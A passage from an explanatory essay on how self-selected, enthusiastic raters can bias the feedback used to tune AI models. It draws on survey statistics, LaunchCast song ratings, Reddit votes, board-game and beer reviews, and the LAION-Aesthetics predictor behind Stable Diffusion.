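
The example with four users therefore describes a community in which fans of bold pictures are three times as likely to rate as other users. That imbalance is large, but not absurd for enthusiasts. Real imbalances can be much smaller and still make results inaccurate. From a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

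Collecting more ratings helps only slowly. With a correlation of 0.05, ratings from half of all users would be only as accurate as 400 random ones. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) says that a sample of 99% of a population can hardly go wrong, but that one well short of that is easily thrown off by even a small bias. Meanwhile, the usual margin of error keeps shrinking. Meng summarizes the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". For the 10,000 ratings, the margin would be about 0.02, but the real error is 25 times as large.

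This algebra applies to any group of raters and proves nothing about a particular one. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the ratings alone, because they contain no information about people who didn't rate. Meng could estimate it because an election later revealed how everyone had voted. No comparable event reveals what all chatbot users prefer, so a developer would have to ask silent users for their opinions, or find people who had rated things they hadn't chosen to rate.

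### Songs people chose and songs they were given

In 2006, listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service, rated songs both by choice and by assignment. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) describes the study, which recruited US listeners through a link in the radio player. Each participant answered some questions and then rated ten songs that the researchers drew at random from a list of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. The main analysis covers 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs while using the service normally. The researchers could therefore compare these people's ratings of assigned songs with the ratings they had given by choice, on the same five-point scale and for songs from the same list.

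In *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) reanalysed data on 2,361 of the listeners. When listeners chose which songs to rate, ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, with one star the most common and five stars next. When the researchers picked songs at random, one star was again the most common, but each higher rating was rarer than the one below it, and very few songs got five stars. Marlin and colleagues report that ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. Anyone who relied on the voluntary ratings would have greatly overestimated how much of the music listeners loved.

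In about 1,700 cases, a participant happened to be assigned a song they had rated before, and the two ratings agreed well, so the study hadn't simply put people in a worse mood. The difference came from which songs people had chosen to rate. About 65% of participants said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Participants also estimated how often they rated songs, depending on how they felt about them.

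| Opinion of the song | Listeners who rate such songs "very often" | Listeners who do so infrequently or never |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 10% |
| Don't like | 64% | 13% |
| Neutral | 37% | 37% |
| Like | 73% | 2% |
| Love | 94% | 1% |

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute the dip in the middle to how LaunchCast worked. Listeners could control their station only by rating songs, so they rated songs they loved in order to hear them more and songs they hated in order to hear them less. They had no reason to rate songs they felt indifferent about. The researchers expect some bias of this kind wherever users choose what to rate, but its shape will depend on what users gain by rating. Giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up doesn't get the user a different answer, so the LaunchCast pattern may not carry over.

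Paid raters show a similar bias when they choose what to rate. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) uses a dataset in which 290 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated coats they had selected and then 16 coats assigned at random. It reports that the two sets of ratings had completely different distributions.

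Both experiments compare the same people in two situations. They show that a person's voluntary ratings misrepresent that person's tastes, which is already a problem for a developer who learns from feedback buttons. But they can't show whether people who rate have different tastes from people who never do. The 5,400 listeners had all rated before and had volunteered for the study, so LaunchCast users who never rate are missing from both sets.

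The distinction matters for AI because feedback channels give users different choices. With a feedback button, users choose both whether to take part and which answers to mark. In a rating drive like Midjourney's, the company picks the images, which largely removes the LaunchCast problem of raters choosing what to rate, but the company's fans still choose whether to take part. Arena falls in between, since visitors write their own prompts and can leave without voting.

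A developer who tests a model on the same kind of ratings it learned from may notice nothing wrong. Marlin and colleagues imagine a site where people leave only five-star ratings. A system trained on these ratings would predict five stars for everything, and it would score perfectly when tested on more ratings from the site, even if users would have given one star to every item they left unrated.

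### Why reviews pile up at five stars

Shoppers' reviews usually form a J shape, with a tall peak at five stars, a small one at one star, and little in between. Amazon's ratings look like this, and around 2009 about 90% of ratings on YouTube were the maximum five stars. Hu and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Stoikov and colleagues, attribute the J shape to two biases. People mostly buy things they expect to like (acquisition bias), and buyers with middling experiences tend not to write reviews (underreporting bias).

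An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose that if 1,000 people all tried a blender, they would have the opinions shown in the table.

| Opinion | Everyone | Chance of buying | Buyers | Chance of reviewing | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 100 | 20% | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| 2 stars | 200 | 20% | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 3 stars | 400 | 30% | 120 | 5% | 6 |
| 4 stars | 200 | 60% | 120 | 10% | 12 |
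| 5 stars | 100 | 80% | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| Average | 3.0 | | 3.5 | | 3.9 |

Three stars is the most common opinion among the public but one of the rarest in the reviews. If all 1,000 people had bought the blender, the same reviewing habits would have produced 40, 20, 20, 20 and 40 reviews from one star to five, with an average of 3. The reviews peak at one and five stars because people with moderate opinions review less often, and the five-star peak is taller because people who buy the blender are more likely to like it. LaunchCast's voluntary ratings had a taller peak at one star, probably because a radio station plays many songs that its listeners didn't choose.

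Whether acquisition bias is an error depends on the target population. People who dislike chatbots rarely use them, so a company can ignore their preferences if it only wants to please its current users. Underreporting is a problem even for that company, because the users who don't give feedback are also its customers.

Many users still don't vote when star ratings are replaced with a choice between two answers. Suppose 60 of 100 users slightly prefer a plain answer and 40 strongly prefer a lively one. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second vote, the lively answer wins by 20 votes to 6. Perhaps people who care more deserve more say, but a developer who reads this result as a majority verdict will make the chatbot livelier than most users want.

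Strong feelings are also often about one aspect of the thing being rated. In *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions*, a study of online hotel booking, Zhu, Lo and colleagues (2022) note that reviewers tend to report the aspects of a stay that impressed them most instead of weighing all of them equally. Similarly, a chatbot user may reward a kind tone without having checked the facts.

Not all extreme ratings come from enthusiasts, though. On Yelp, Stoikov and colleagues found the most polarised ratings among people who had rated fewer than five times. Most of these people's ratings were five stars, with a second large peak at one, while more active users' averages peaked at about four. The researchers infer that underreporting fades as people get used to the site. However, some of the contrast arises because they plotted each user's average. A user with a single one-star rating has an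 average of one, while a hundred mixed ratings average out somewhere in the middle.

### Who volunteers for AI datasets

Most evidence about volunteers for AI datasets describes who they are, with very little on how their wishes differ from other people's. OpenAssistant's contributors were mostly young and 89.1% men, most participants at the Basque rating event had a university degree, and Arena publishes no breakdown of its visitors. The people who use chatbots are far more varied. Ziems and colleagues mention students who want homework help, professionals drafting reports, non-native speakers translating text, and people seeking mental health support.

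A lopsided group of raters gives a wrong answer only if the over-represented people want something different. Suppose that 60% of men and 50% of women prefer short answers, and that half the target population is men. The correct figure is then 55%, but a group with OpenAssistant's share of men would give 58.9%. For such a group, the error is always 0.39 times the gap between men and women, so it disappears on any question where they agree. An error of about four points would reverse the result only where opinion is closely divided.

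The greater risk may be that volunteers differ from other people in ways that age and sex don't reveal. A 26-year-old man who spends his evenings writing and grading chatbot answers without pay probably cares about chatbots more than most men his age, and he may want longer answers, franker ones, or jokes about programming. If so, volunteers who matched the population in age and sex would still be unrepresentative.

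How much volunteers' own tastes matter also depends on what the organisers ask them to do. Ziems and colleagues point out that managers or clients often decide which values paid annotators should apply. Strict instructions of that kind leave much less room for personal taste than Midjourney's request that people pick the image they find more beautiful.

### What Reddit votes get wrong

Some of the gap between votes and preferences has causes other than unusual tastes. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to measure how well votes on the discussion site Reddit reflect what people like. Players saw pairs of images posted in one of eight Reddit forums, said which image they preferred, and guessed which had received more votes. They saw the scores only after answering. In about a week in 2017, 2,660 people judged 400 pairs, with around 50 judgments per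 pair.

In 68% of pairs, most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reddit scores predicted preferences much better when they were far apart. Players preferred an image from the top 5% of its forum over one from the bottom half nearly 90% of the time. Within the top quarter, differences in score barely predicted which image players preferred.

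Glenski and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to social influence and to the way Reddit displays posts. Posts with more votes move up the page, so more people see a post that gets a few early votes and it collects more, while an equally good post without them sinks. They cite an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who set up eight copies of an online music market that ordered songs by previous downloads. The best songs, as judged by people choosing independently, rarely ended up at the bottom and the worst rarely stayed at the top, but the order of the rest was unpredictable.

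Influence can't explain the whole mismatch, because some of it is due to chance. Players often disagreed with one another, and a group of 50 won't reliably identify the majority when people are nearly evenly split. If 55% of all potential players preferred one image, a random group of 50 would favour the other about a fifth of the time. But chance doesn't explain everything either, since Reddit's votes matched the players' choice in only about 75% of the pairs on which players agreed most.

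Regular Reddit users did no better than outsiders at guessing which image had won. Players active in the forum an image came from were right 62.8% of the time, compared with 63.5% for other players. If the forums had strong tastes of their own, members should have done better. Votes in smaller forums also matched the players' preferences better than votes in large ones, although one might expect a small group of devotees to have odder tastes. Glenski and colleagues suggest that posts in small forums compete less for attention, so early luck matters less, but they caution against reading much into a pattern across eight forums.

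These results are weak evidence against the idea that enthusiasts want different things from everyone else. The comparison between members and outsiders tested how well they predicted Reddit's votes, and a person can know a crowd's taste without sharing it. So few of the players were active members that the comparison could have missed a real gap of four or five points. The players were also volunteers, most of whom probably came from Reddit, and only 6.7% of those who answered a questionnaire said they didn't use the site. The researchers had also chosen forums where specialist knowledge mattered little.

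The findings about social influence apply mainly where raters can see what others think. On a site that displays likes under each picture, early likes can attract more likes, as upvotes do on Reddit. Arena's visitors don't know which models they are judging when they vote, so a model's popularity can't easily sway them. If their votes differ from what other people want, the cause is more likely a difference in taste or in what prompts people to vote.

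### When different people want the same thing

Glenski and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of YouTube by Figueiredo and colleagues, who asked small groups of Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two videos. When the workers clearly agreed on one, it almost always had more views. But a video with far more views was often not a clear favourite. Glenski and colleagues think taste may explain why the sites differ, because people choose videos largely by topic, whereas someone who prefers cats to dogs can still appreciate an excellent picture of a dog.

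Meng's formula for the error multiplies the correlation between volunteering and opinion by σ, the spread of opinions. If everyone agrees, σ is zero and so is the error, however unusual the raters are. The correlation also changes with the question, so the same raters can be a reliable guide to spelling mistakes and a poor one to humour.

Suppose enthusiasts are 10% of an image generator's users but cast 90% of the votes. One pair of images shows a hand with five fingers and a hand with six. If 99% of enthusiasts and 97% of other users prefer five fingers, that image wins 98.8% of the votes. Among all users, 97.2% prefer it, so the difference is too small to matter. The same voters also compare a street in dramatic light with the same street in ordinary light. If 80% of enthusiasts but only 40% of other users prefer the dramatic version, it wins 76% of the votes, although only 44% of all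 users prefer it.

Volunteers are therefore most useful for telling good work from bad. This fits the findings that Reddit's votes were reliable only when the scores were far apart, and that Arena's visitors agreed with experts about which model was better overall when one was much stronger. Volunteers are less useful for choosing between two competent results, which differ mostly in style. As a model improves, more of the pairs raters see will be like this. For example, volunteers who helped an early version draw hands properly could push a later one toward lighting that most users don't want.

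## Whether enthusiasts rate extremes higher, in games, beer and generated images

People can prefer dramatic light to ordinary light without wanting it to become more dramatic every year. A quality intensifies only if enthusiasts rate stronger versions of it higher than other people do. Board games and beer are good places to check this because hobbyists have rated tens of thousands of each, and games vary in how complicated they are, as beers do in how hoppy and bitter they are. Ratings of AI-generated pictures are scarcer, but one set helped decide which pictures an early image generator was trained on.

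### Complicated games and high ratings

Members of BoardGameGeek rate games from 1 to 10 and vote on each game's complexity, which the site calls "weight", from 1 to 5. *Diving into BoardGameGeek* (van Elteren, 2022) lists weights of 1.3 for Monopoly, 2.3 for Catan and 3.7 for chess.

More complex games tend to have higher average ratings. In January 2023, the straight line that best fitted 17,615 games, all published before 2022 and with at least 50 ratings each, was

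average rating = 5.244 + 0.588 × complexity

The line predicts an average rating of about 5.8 for a game of the lowest possible complexity and 8.2 for one of the highest. Complexity explains 29% of the variation in average ratings, so the line's squared errors are 29% smaller than those from guessing the same rating for every game. Van Elteren got 30% with a different kind of model and 19 million ratings.

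Wray and Lingwall (2015), in *Are Boardgames Getting Better?*, looked separately at games from 1994, 2004 and 2014 and found that ratings rose almost in a straight line with complexity in all three years. Newer games also have higher ratings, but even if they tend to be more complex, age can't fully explain the link between complexity and ratings.

Subtracting the line's prediction from each game's average removes this tilt from the ranking. The difference, called the residual, measures how much higher a game is rated than others of the same complexity. Suppose two games both average 8.0, one with a complexity of 1.3 and the other 3.9. The line predicts 6.0 for the first and 7.5 for the second, so their residuals are 2.0 and 0.5, and the simpler game ranks higher.

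A game with fifty devoted fans could still come first if games were ranked only by residuals. BoardGameGeek's ranking seems to prevent this by adding about 2,000 imaginary votes of 5.5 to every game. These hardly change the average for a game with 50,000 real votes, but they pull the average for a game with fifty close to 5.5. The corrected ranking in the table makes a similar adjustment.

| Game | Complexity | Rank on the site | Rank after correction |
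|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomhaven | 3.89 | 1 | 40 |
| Terraforming Mars | 3.26 | 5 | 23 |
| Pandemic Legacy: Season 1 | 2.83 | 3 | 2 |
| Codenames | 1.27 | 116 | 3 |
| Crokinole | 1.24 | 54 | 1 |
| Just One | 1.05 | 144 | 4 |

Gloomhaven is a long fantasy campaign, Codenames is a party game about guessing words, and Crokinole is a nineteenth-century game of flicking discs across a board. Crokinole also ranked first in Van Elteren's version of the correction.

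The correction removes the link between complexity and ratings whatever its cause. If designers put more care into complex games, it penalises those games for being better. It also can't turn BoardGameGeek members' ratings into the public's, because comparing simple games only with other simple games doesn't change who rated them. The card game UNO rises only from 5.32 to 5.94, and The Game of Life from 4.33 to 4.93, so both remain far below the leaders. *An analysis of board games* (2018) notes that the games people most commonly own, such as Monopoly and Scrabble, are under-represented on the site, whose members are probably more invested in the hobby than the average player.

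### Who sits down to a four-hour game

The slope of 0.588 looks like good evidence that hobbyists favour complexity, but it could also come from acquisition bias, since people who dislike complex games rarely play them. Jonathan Franklin, a contributor quoted by Wray and Lingwall, suggests that with so many games to choose from, players can stick to the kinds they like and rate them all highly.

A hypothetical games club illustrates how large this effect can be. Fifty members prefer complex games and fifty prefer simple ones. Each gives an 8 to the kind they prefer and a 5 to the other kind. All hundred play and rate a twenty-minute word game, which averages 6.5. Only the fifty who prefer complex games play and rate a four-hour campaign, which averages 8. The campaign scores 1.5 points higher even though the club's tastes are evenly split. The regression predicts a similar gap, 1.54 points,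 between a game as complex as Gloomhaven and one as simple as Codenames.

Since the club is imaginary, the match shows only that avoidance could account for a gap this large. Real members probably both like complexity more than the public does and avoid games they expect to dislike. Ratings on the site can't separate these two effects. A study could do so by assigning games at random, as LaunchCast's researchers did with songs, but few people would play a four-hour game they hadn't chosen.

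Comparing raters by how active they are partly tests whether enthusiasts rate extremes higher. Van Elteren divided BoardGameGeek's 410,000 raters into three groups that each supplied a third of the ratings. The very active group, 6% of users, gave an average rating of 6.9, compared with 7.2 for the active group and 8.1 for everyone else. People who have rated hundreds of games thus give lower ratings on average than those who have rated a few. This is probably because people who rate only a few games pick their favourites, while those who rate hundreds also include many mediocre ones.

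We can't infer what the very active group likes from its lower average, however, because a person can give low scores overall and still rate complex games two points above simple ones. Van Elteren compared the groups' averages but not how strongly each group favoured complexity, the comparison that would test intensification.

Enthusiasm for a particular game raises its ratings, the opposite of the effect of long experience of the hobby. Van Elteren collected the site's ratings in 2019, 2020 and 2022 and could compare the same games over time. Games published in 2020 averaged 7.8 that year but only 7.2 two years later, probably because the first people to play a game are those who were most eager for it. The gap closes after about five years. This early enthusiasm probably explains part of the 0.8-point lead that Wray and Lingwall found in mid-2015 for games from 2014 over games from 2004.

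### Whether games keep getting more complex

If ratings rewarded complexity and designers responded, the best-rated games should have become steadily more complicated. A blogger at The Thoughtful Gamer averaged the complexity of the ten highest-ranked games from each year since 1995. The average rose from about 2.5 to about 3 in the mid-2000s. It dipped a little after 2011, but games from 2017 had the second-highest average of any year. The blogger concluded that an earlier impression, that complexity had peaked around 2012, was wrong, and suggested that it came from seeing many more light games while writing for a general audience.

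Ten games a year is a small sample, and members' idea of complexity may have shifted. Members rate the new editions of Through the Ages and War of the Ring about 0.2 points more complex than the old ones, although the editions are very similar. Most larger counts also show a rise in complexity. *An analysis of board games* found an increase among new games since the early 2000s. BoardGameWire's *Solo play is now one of board gaming’s defining mechanisms* reports on a study of 104,000 titles from 1930 to 2025, which found modest rises in complexity and playing time. Wray and Lingwall, who compared only three years, saw little sign of a general increase.

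This is slow movement in the direction that intensification predicts, but it doesn't show that ratings caused it. Designers now have far more rules to borrow from, since the number of distinct mechanisms in the site's listings grew from 69 for games of the 1930s to 192 for those of the 2020s, and modern games often combine several. Hobbyists also buy games, so a publisher could follow their taste without looking at BoardGameGeek.

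### Learning to like hops

McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, followed individual reviewers to see how taste changes with experience. They used 15 million ratings from the beer sites BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, the wine site CellarTracker, and Amazon's film and fine-food sections. Their starting point was a standard formula for predicting what a person will give a product:

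predicted rating = α + β_user + β_product + match

Here α is a baseline for all ratings, β_user is how generously the person rates, β_product is how well people like the product, and the last term is how well the product suits this person's tastes. McAuley and Leskovec fitted a separate version of the formula for each of five levels of experience. Reviewers could move up through the levels at any speed, start partway up or never reach the top, but they could not move back down.

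The program inferred each reviewer's levels from their ratings by alternating between two steps. It fitted the five formulas using its current estimates of everyone's levels, then found the sequence of levels that best predicted each person's ratings. It repeated both steps until the levels stopped changing. Reviewers with fewer than 50 ratings had too short a history for this, so the program treated them all as one person.

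McAuley and Leskovec call people on the first level beginners and those on the fifth experts, but they didn't test anyone's knowledge of beer. A level could represent anything that changes in one direction as people keep reviewing, and McAuley and Leskovec acknowledge that experience is only an interpretation. They also don't claim that experts are better judges.

The model's results show that people change at their own pace. The researchers compared it with a version in which the whole community moved through five stages together. Letting each person progress separately cut the squared prediction error by a further 13% on average on a random selection of reviews. A reviewer's ratings therefore resemble those of other people at the same stage, even if they reviewed years apart. Changes in a site's membership or in fashion can't easily produce this pattern, so at least some of the change happens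 within individuals.

On RateBeer, the difference between experts' and beginners' ratings depends on how hoppy the beer is. Experts rate almost all strong ales higher than beginners do and almost all lagers lower, by up to half a star out of five. Both groups prefer strong ales to lagers, but experts prefer them by a wider margin, so the difference is an intensification of a shared preference.

Experts generally have stronger opinions about both good and bad beers. Everybody on RateBeer dislikes Bud Light and likes Firestone XV, but experts feel most strongly about both. McAuley and Leskovec found the same pattern clearly in film reviews, and to a lesser extent on BeerAdvocate and in food reviews.

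Part of that pattern, though, comes from how the averages are calculated. A product's average rating includes the experts' ratings, and on most of the sites the top level contains the most reviews. Beers that experts happen to like more than beginners do will therefore tend to have high averages, which makes experts look especially generous to the best beers. The finding about hops is more reliable, because whether a beer is a lager or a strong ale doesn't depend on how people rate it.

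McAuley and Leskovec also conclude that no product is liked by experts and disliked by beginners, or the reverse. This is convincing for beers well above or below the average, since the two groups' ratings never differ by much more than half a star. A middling beer could still fall slightly above the average for one group and slightly below it for the other.

The wine site showed no such effect, so experience doesn't always bring a taste for stronger versions. One possible reason is that its users give nearly every wine a high score, most above 4.25 when converted to a five-star scale, which leaves little room for experts and beginners to differ. Another is that experience may not push wine drinkers' tastes in one direction.

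The beginners in this study had joined a beer-rating site and, except for those the program grouped together, went on to write at least 50 reviews. McAuley and Leskovec remark that such people are probably somewhat expert already. The ratings of RateBeer's experts and of someone who buys a mass-market lager for a barbecue could therefore differ by much more than half a star, and the direction of preference might also reverse.

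People who don't acquire the taste tend to leave. McAuley and Leskovec counted a reviewer as gone after six months without a review. Those who left started at about the same level as those who stayed but progressed more slowly, a difference visible within their first few reviews. On a beer site, these departures would add to the shift toward hops.

*When Sheep Shop* (2018) examined ratings on RateBeer and BeerAdvocate from 2001 to August 2017 and found that the average rose from year to year while the spread shrank. This counts against the idea that opinions on these sites grow more extreme over time, but it leaves open whether strong ales pulled further ahead of lagers. Scores can move closer together because members have changed how they use the scale, or because they have stopped ordering beers they expect to dislike.

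### How agreement makes an average extreme

McAuley and Leskovec also found that experts' ratings of the same beer are closer together than beginners' ratings, which may explain how experts' averages become more extreme. Suppose ten beginners and ten experts try a strong ale. Five beginners give it 4.5 stars and five give it 3.5, for an average of 4.0. Nine experts give it 4.5 and one gives it 3.5, for an average of 4.4. The experts' average is 0.4 stars higher even though no expert gave a higher score than the keenest beginners.

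This would also explain why McAuley and Leskovec found that beginners' ratings are spread as widely as experts' across all the products each person reviewed. If beginners' scores vary because of personal quirks and experts' because of shared views about which beers are good, the overall spread can be the same while the averages differ. If experts felt more strongly about everything, their ratings should be more spread out than beginners'.

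Agreement among raters has an even larger effect on a reward model. If 60% of beginners choose the strong ale over a lager, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the ale 0.41 points ahead. If 90% of experts choose it, the lead is 2.20 points, more than five times as large. Tuning a beer-recommending chatbot on the experts' choices would push it much harder toward hops, even if each expert cared no more about hops than the beginners who like them.

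### From a chat bot to Stable Diffusion

The best-documented case of enthusiasts rating generated images is Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of more than 238,000 images. John David Pressman, then a researcher at the image-generation company Stability AI, gave communities interested in AI art access to a bot on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers typed prompts, the bot made pictures, and the volunteers scored them from 1 to 10.

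Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found that the scores came from 294 raters, and that the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. Most images have only one rating. Pressman's notes describe the volunteers as mostly developers and enthusiasts of open-source AI, probably living mainly in the United States and Europe, and caution that their taste would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, observes that this kind of self-selection is common. Anyone can use the sites and chat forums that collect such ratings, but most of those who do are already interested in synthetic images and know where to vote.

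LAION, the non-profit behind OpenAssistant, used the Simulacra ratings to build the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which predicts the score a person would give a picture. *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022), a blog post by LAION's founder, describes the process. An existing AI model called CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers that represent its content, and the predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Schuhmann trained the first version on 5,000 Simulacra ratings. The second used 176,000 of them, plus ratings of 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs.

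Schuhmann chose a simple design for the final predictor partly because he preferred the pictures it ranked highest, although some more complex versions predicted people's scores slightly more accurately. The predictor was therefore shaped by his own taste as well as the raters'.

LAION then ran the predictor over 2.37 billion captioned pictures from the web. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and the team behind the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on those. 12 million scored 6 or more, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. The tastes of a few hundred volunteers influenced, through this filter, a generator that millions of people could use, without anyone rating the generator's own output.

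### What the predictor scores highly

Taylor and colleagues audited the second version by examining which pictures in three collections it scored highly. The first collection was LAION's own set of 1.2 billion web pictures with scores of at least 4.5. They searched its captions for words about identity and checked whether each word appeared more or less often than expected among pictures that scored 6.5 or more.

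Words for women had the strongest positive association with the top group of any tested, and appeared in 15,706 of its captions. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common in the group than chance would predict. "Lesbian" appeared in 20 captions and "transgender" in nine. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented, and mentions of Jews and Muslims were under-represented. The top group also drew more heavily on websites where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and Flickr.

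The second collection was 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, of which only 177 scored 6.5 or more. The table shows the results for some of its 19 departments.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% |
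| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 865 | 4.73 | 1.3% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

Of the 177 top images, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, mostly landscapes by Hokusai and Hiroshige. Nearly all the rest were oil paintings, watercolours and photographs by Western artists. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", with white Western taste as the standard for the world's art.

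The museum results fit that description only in part. Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have admired for centuries, had the lowest median. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts scored almost as low, with 12 of its 37,709 images scoring 6 or more. Departments full of statues, pots and jewellery scored low wherever the objects came from, and those full of flat pictures scored higher. Taylor and colleagues recognise that the predictor's tendency to score flat, realistic pictures higher may explain some of the differences. Separating the effect of culture from that of medium would require comparing the same kind of object, such as paintings or pots, across cultures.

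The third collection, 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, comes closer to doing that because it is mainly modern Western art. Here the differences vary with style and subject.

| Subject or style | Artworks | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 47% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 40% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 35% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 6% |
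| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 39% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 38% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 9% |
| Pop art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2% |

None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more. Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, had 208 of 214 works at 6.5 or above, while Picasso had one of 762 and Salvador Dalí had none of 479.

Taylor and colleagues connect the over-representation of women in captions to the "male gaze", a tradition of depicting women to please male viewers. The WikiArt scores complicate this reading, because nude paintings scored far below portraits, and they should have done well if the predictor mainly favored pictures that put women on display. The caption result might instead reflect the predictor's higher scores for portraits, if captions mention the subject's gender more often for portraits of women than for portraits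 of men. The audit didn't test this.

The predictor gives its highest scores to conventional, realistic pictures of streets, mountains and faces. This is the reverse of what intensification would produce, since volunteers with a taste for fantasy and the esoteric might have pushed it toward stranger and more elaborate pictures. The predictor has narrowed the range of art that counts as good without pushing any quality to an extreme.

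The audit concentrates on pictures that scored 6.5 or more, but the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on those that scored 5 or more. A cut at 5 would remove over half the images in 15 of the museum's 19 departments and slightly over half of WikiArt's abstract paintings. The same cut removed about three-quarters of the captioned pictures LAION had taken from the web, so an abstract painting was more likely to survive than a typical web picture, though much less likely than a realist landscape. Taylor and colleagues didn't compare generators trained with and without the filter, so its effect on the pictures Stable Diffusion produced remains unmeasured.

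### Why the predictor narrowed

AI enthusiasts rated only some of the predictor's training images. About 60% of the images were photographs from DPChallenge, a site where hobby photographers enter competitions and vote on one another's work. Simulacra supplied 34%, and the logos, which 18 LAION volunteers rated, made up the other 6%. Hobby photographers are also self-selected enthusiasts, but a liking for well-composed street scenes and portraits sounds more like their taste than that of people who generate fantasy art.

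The audit therefore can't show the effect of AI enthusiasts' ratings alone. Testing the first version of the predictor could, since it learned only from Simulacra. If it scores dragons high and Parisian streets low, the photographers' ratings are responsible for the second version's higher scores for conventional images. If it also scores the streets higher, the cause is something both groups' ratings have in common.

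Averaging may be one reason, because each photograph had about 210 votes and the predictor learned only their average. According to Taylor and colleagues, the researchers who first collected these photographs found that voters disagreed most about unconventional ones. Suppose half the voters give an experimental photograph a 9 and the other half give it a 3. It averages 6 and ranks below a pleasant sunset that everyone gives a 7, even though half the voters rated it higher than anyone rated the sunset. A filter that keeps pictures averaging 6.5 or more would discard the experimental photograph.

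Unlike the Simulacra volunteers, the photographers judged how well a picture suited the theme of a competition, and pictures on unhappy themes such as fear got lower scores. The predictor was trained on these scores as if they measured beauty in general, so the competition themes may have led it to give gloomy pictures lower scores.

### Acquired tastes and divided tastes

Beers became hoppier because experience moved drinkers' tastes in the same direction and brought their opinions closer together. Abstract art disappeared from the top scores, perhaps because viewers remain divided about it and mixed ratings lower its average. If so, what happens to a quality depends on whether people's opinions of it converge as they see more of it. Complexity in board games probably follows the same pattern as hops, because it correlates strongly with high ratings, but nobody has tracked individual players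 closely enough to confirm this.

The two processes also depend differently on who rates. An acquired taste distorts a model's tuning because experienced people supply most of the ratings, and the distortion would largely disappear if beginners supplied their share. A divided taste can narrow a model even when the raters perfectly represent its users. If 40% of users prefer abstract pictures and 60% prefer landscapes, landscapes get the higher score under the Bradley–Terry formula. A generator that always made the higher-scoring picture would then make abstract ones only when asked.

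Midjourney's rating drives could produce either result. They could narrow the model's range, because a style that a minority loves will lose to one that a majority mildly prefers. They could also push the model further toward an acquired taste, such as one for dense detail or theatrical light. The daily prize encourages people who have already seen many generated images to submit many ratings, and they are the most likely to have acquired such a taste, if it exists.

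Midjourney could test whether raters acquire a taste for extremes or already have one by showing people the same pairs of images in their first week and again after they had rated ten thousand images. If they chose the more theatrical picture more often the second time, they would have acquired the taste, as RateBeer's reviewers did for hops. If their choices stayed the same but differed from those of people who never rate, the difference would come from who volunteers to rate.

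## Whether the most active members decide for everyone

A community's most active members capture a model only if they supply a large share of the ratings, want something different from other people, and have the power to turn their ratings into decisions. Midjourney's busiest raters, for example, could want more theatrical pictures than other people and still not capture the model, if they supplied only a small share of the ratings or lacked that power. Critics often point to a few very busy members and assume that the other two conditions hold.

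The members who contribute most to a site don't necessarily control it. *slang.gr as a Large-Scale Crowdsourced Resource for Non-Standard Greek* (2026) reports that three people wrote more than a fifth of the 101,957 comments on slang.gr, a Greek slang dictionary. Yet administrators have banned four of the ten people who wrote the most definitions.

On a site that simply adds up votes, however, anyone who votes more has more power. If the busiest raters cast a share s of the votes, and a bold picture gets a share a of their votes and a share o of everyone else's, then

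bold picture's share = s × a + (1 − s) × o

The table shows how much of the busiest raters' vote the bold picture needs in order to win.

| Bold picture's share of other people's votes | Needed if the busiest cast 23% of votes | Needed if the busiest cast 62% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 67% | 53% |
| 40% | 83% | 56% |
| 30% | Can't win | 62% |

A group with 23% of the votes can tip a close contest but can't overturn a clear majority, while a group with 62% can do both even if its members are far from unanimous. The 50 busiest Simulacra raters gave most of the ratings, so they had ample power over the scores, but they skewed the dataset toward their own taste only if it differed from that of the other raters.

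### Who writes and rates Community Notes

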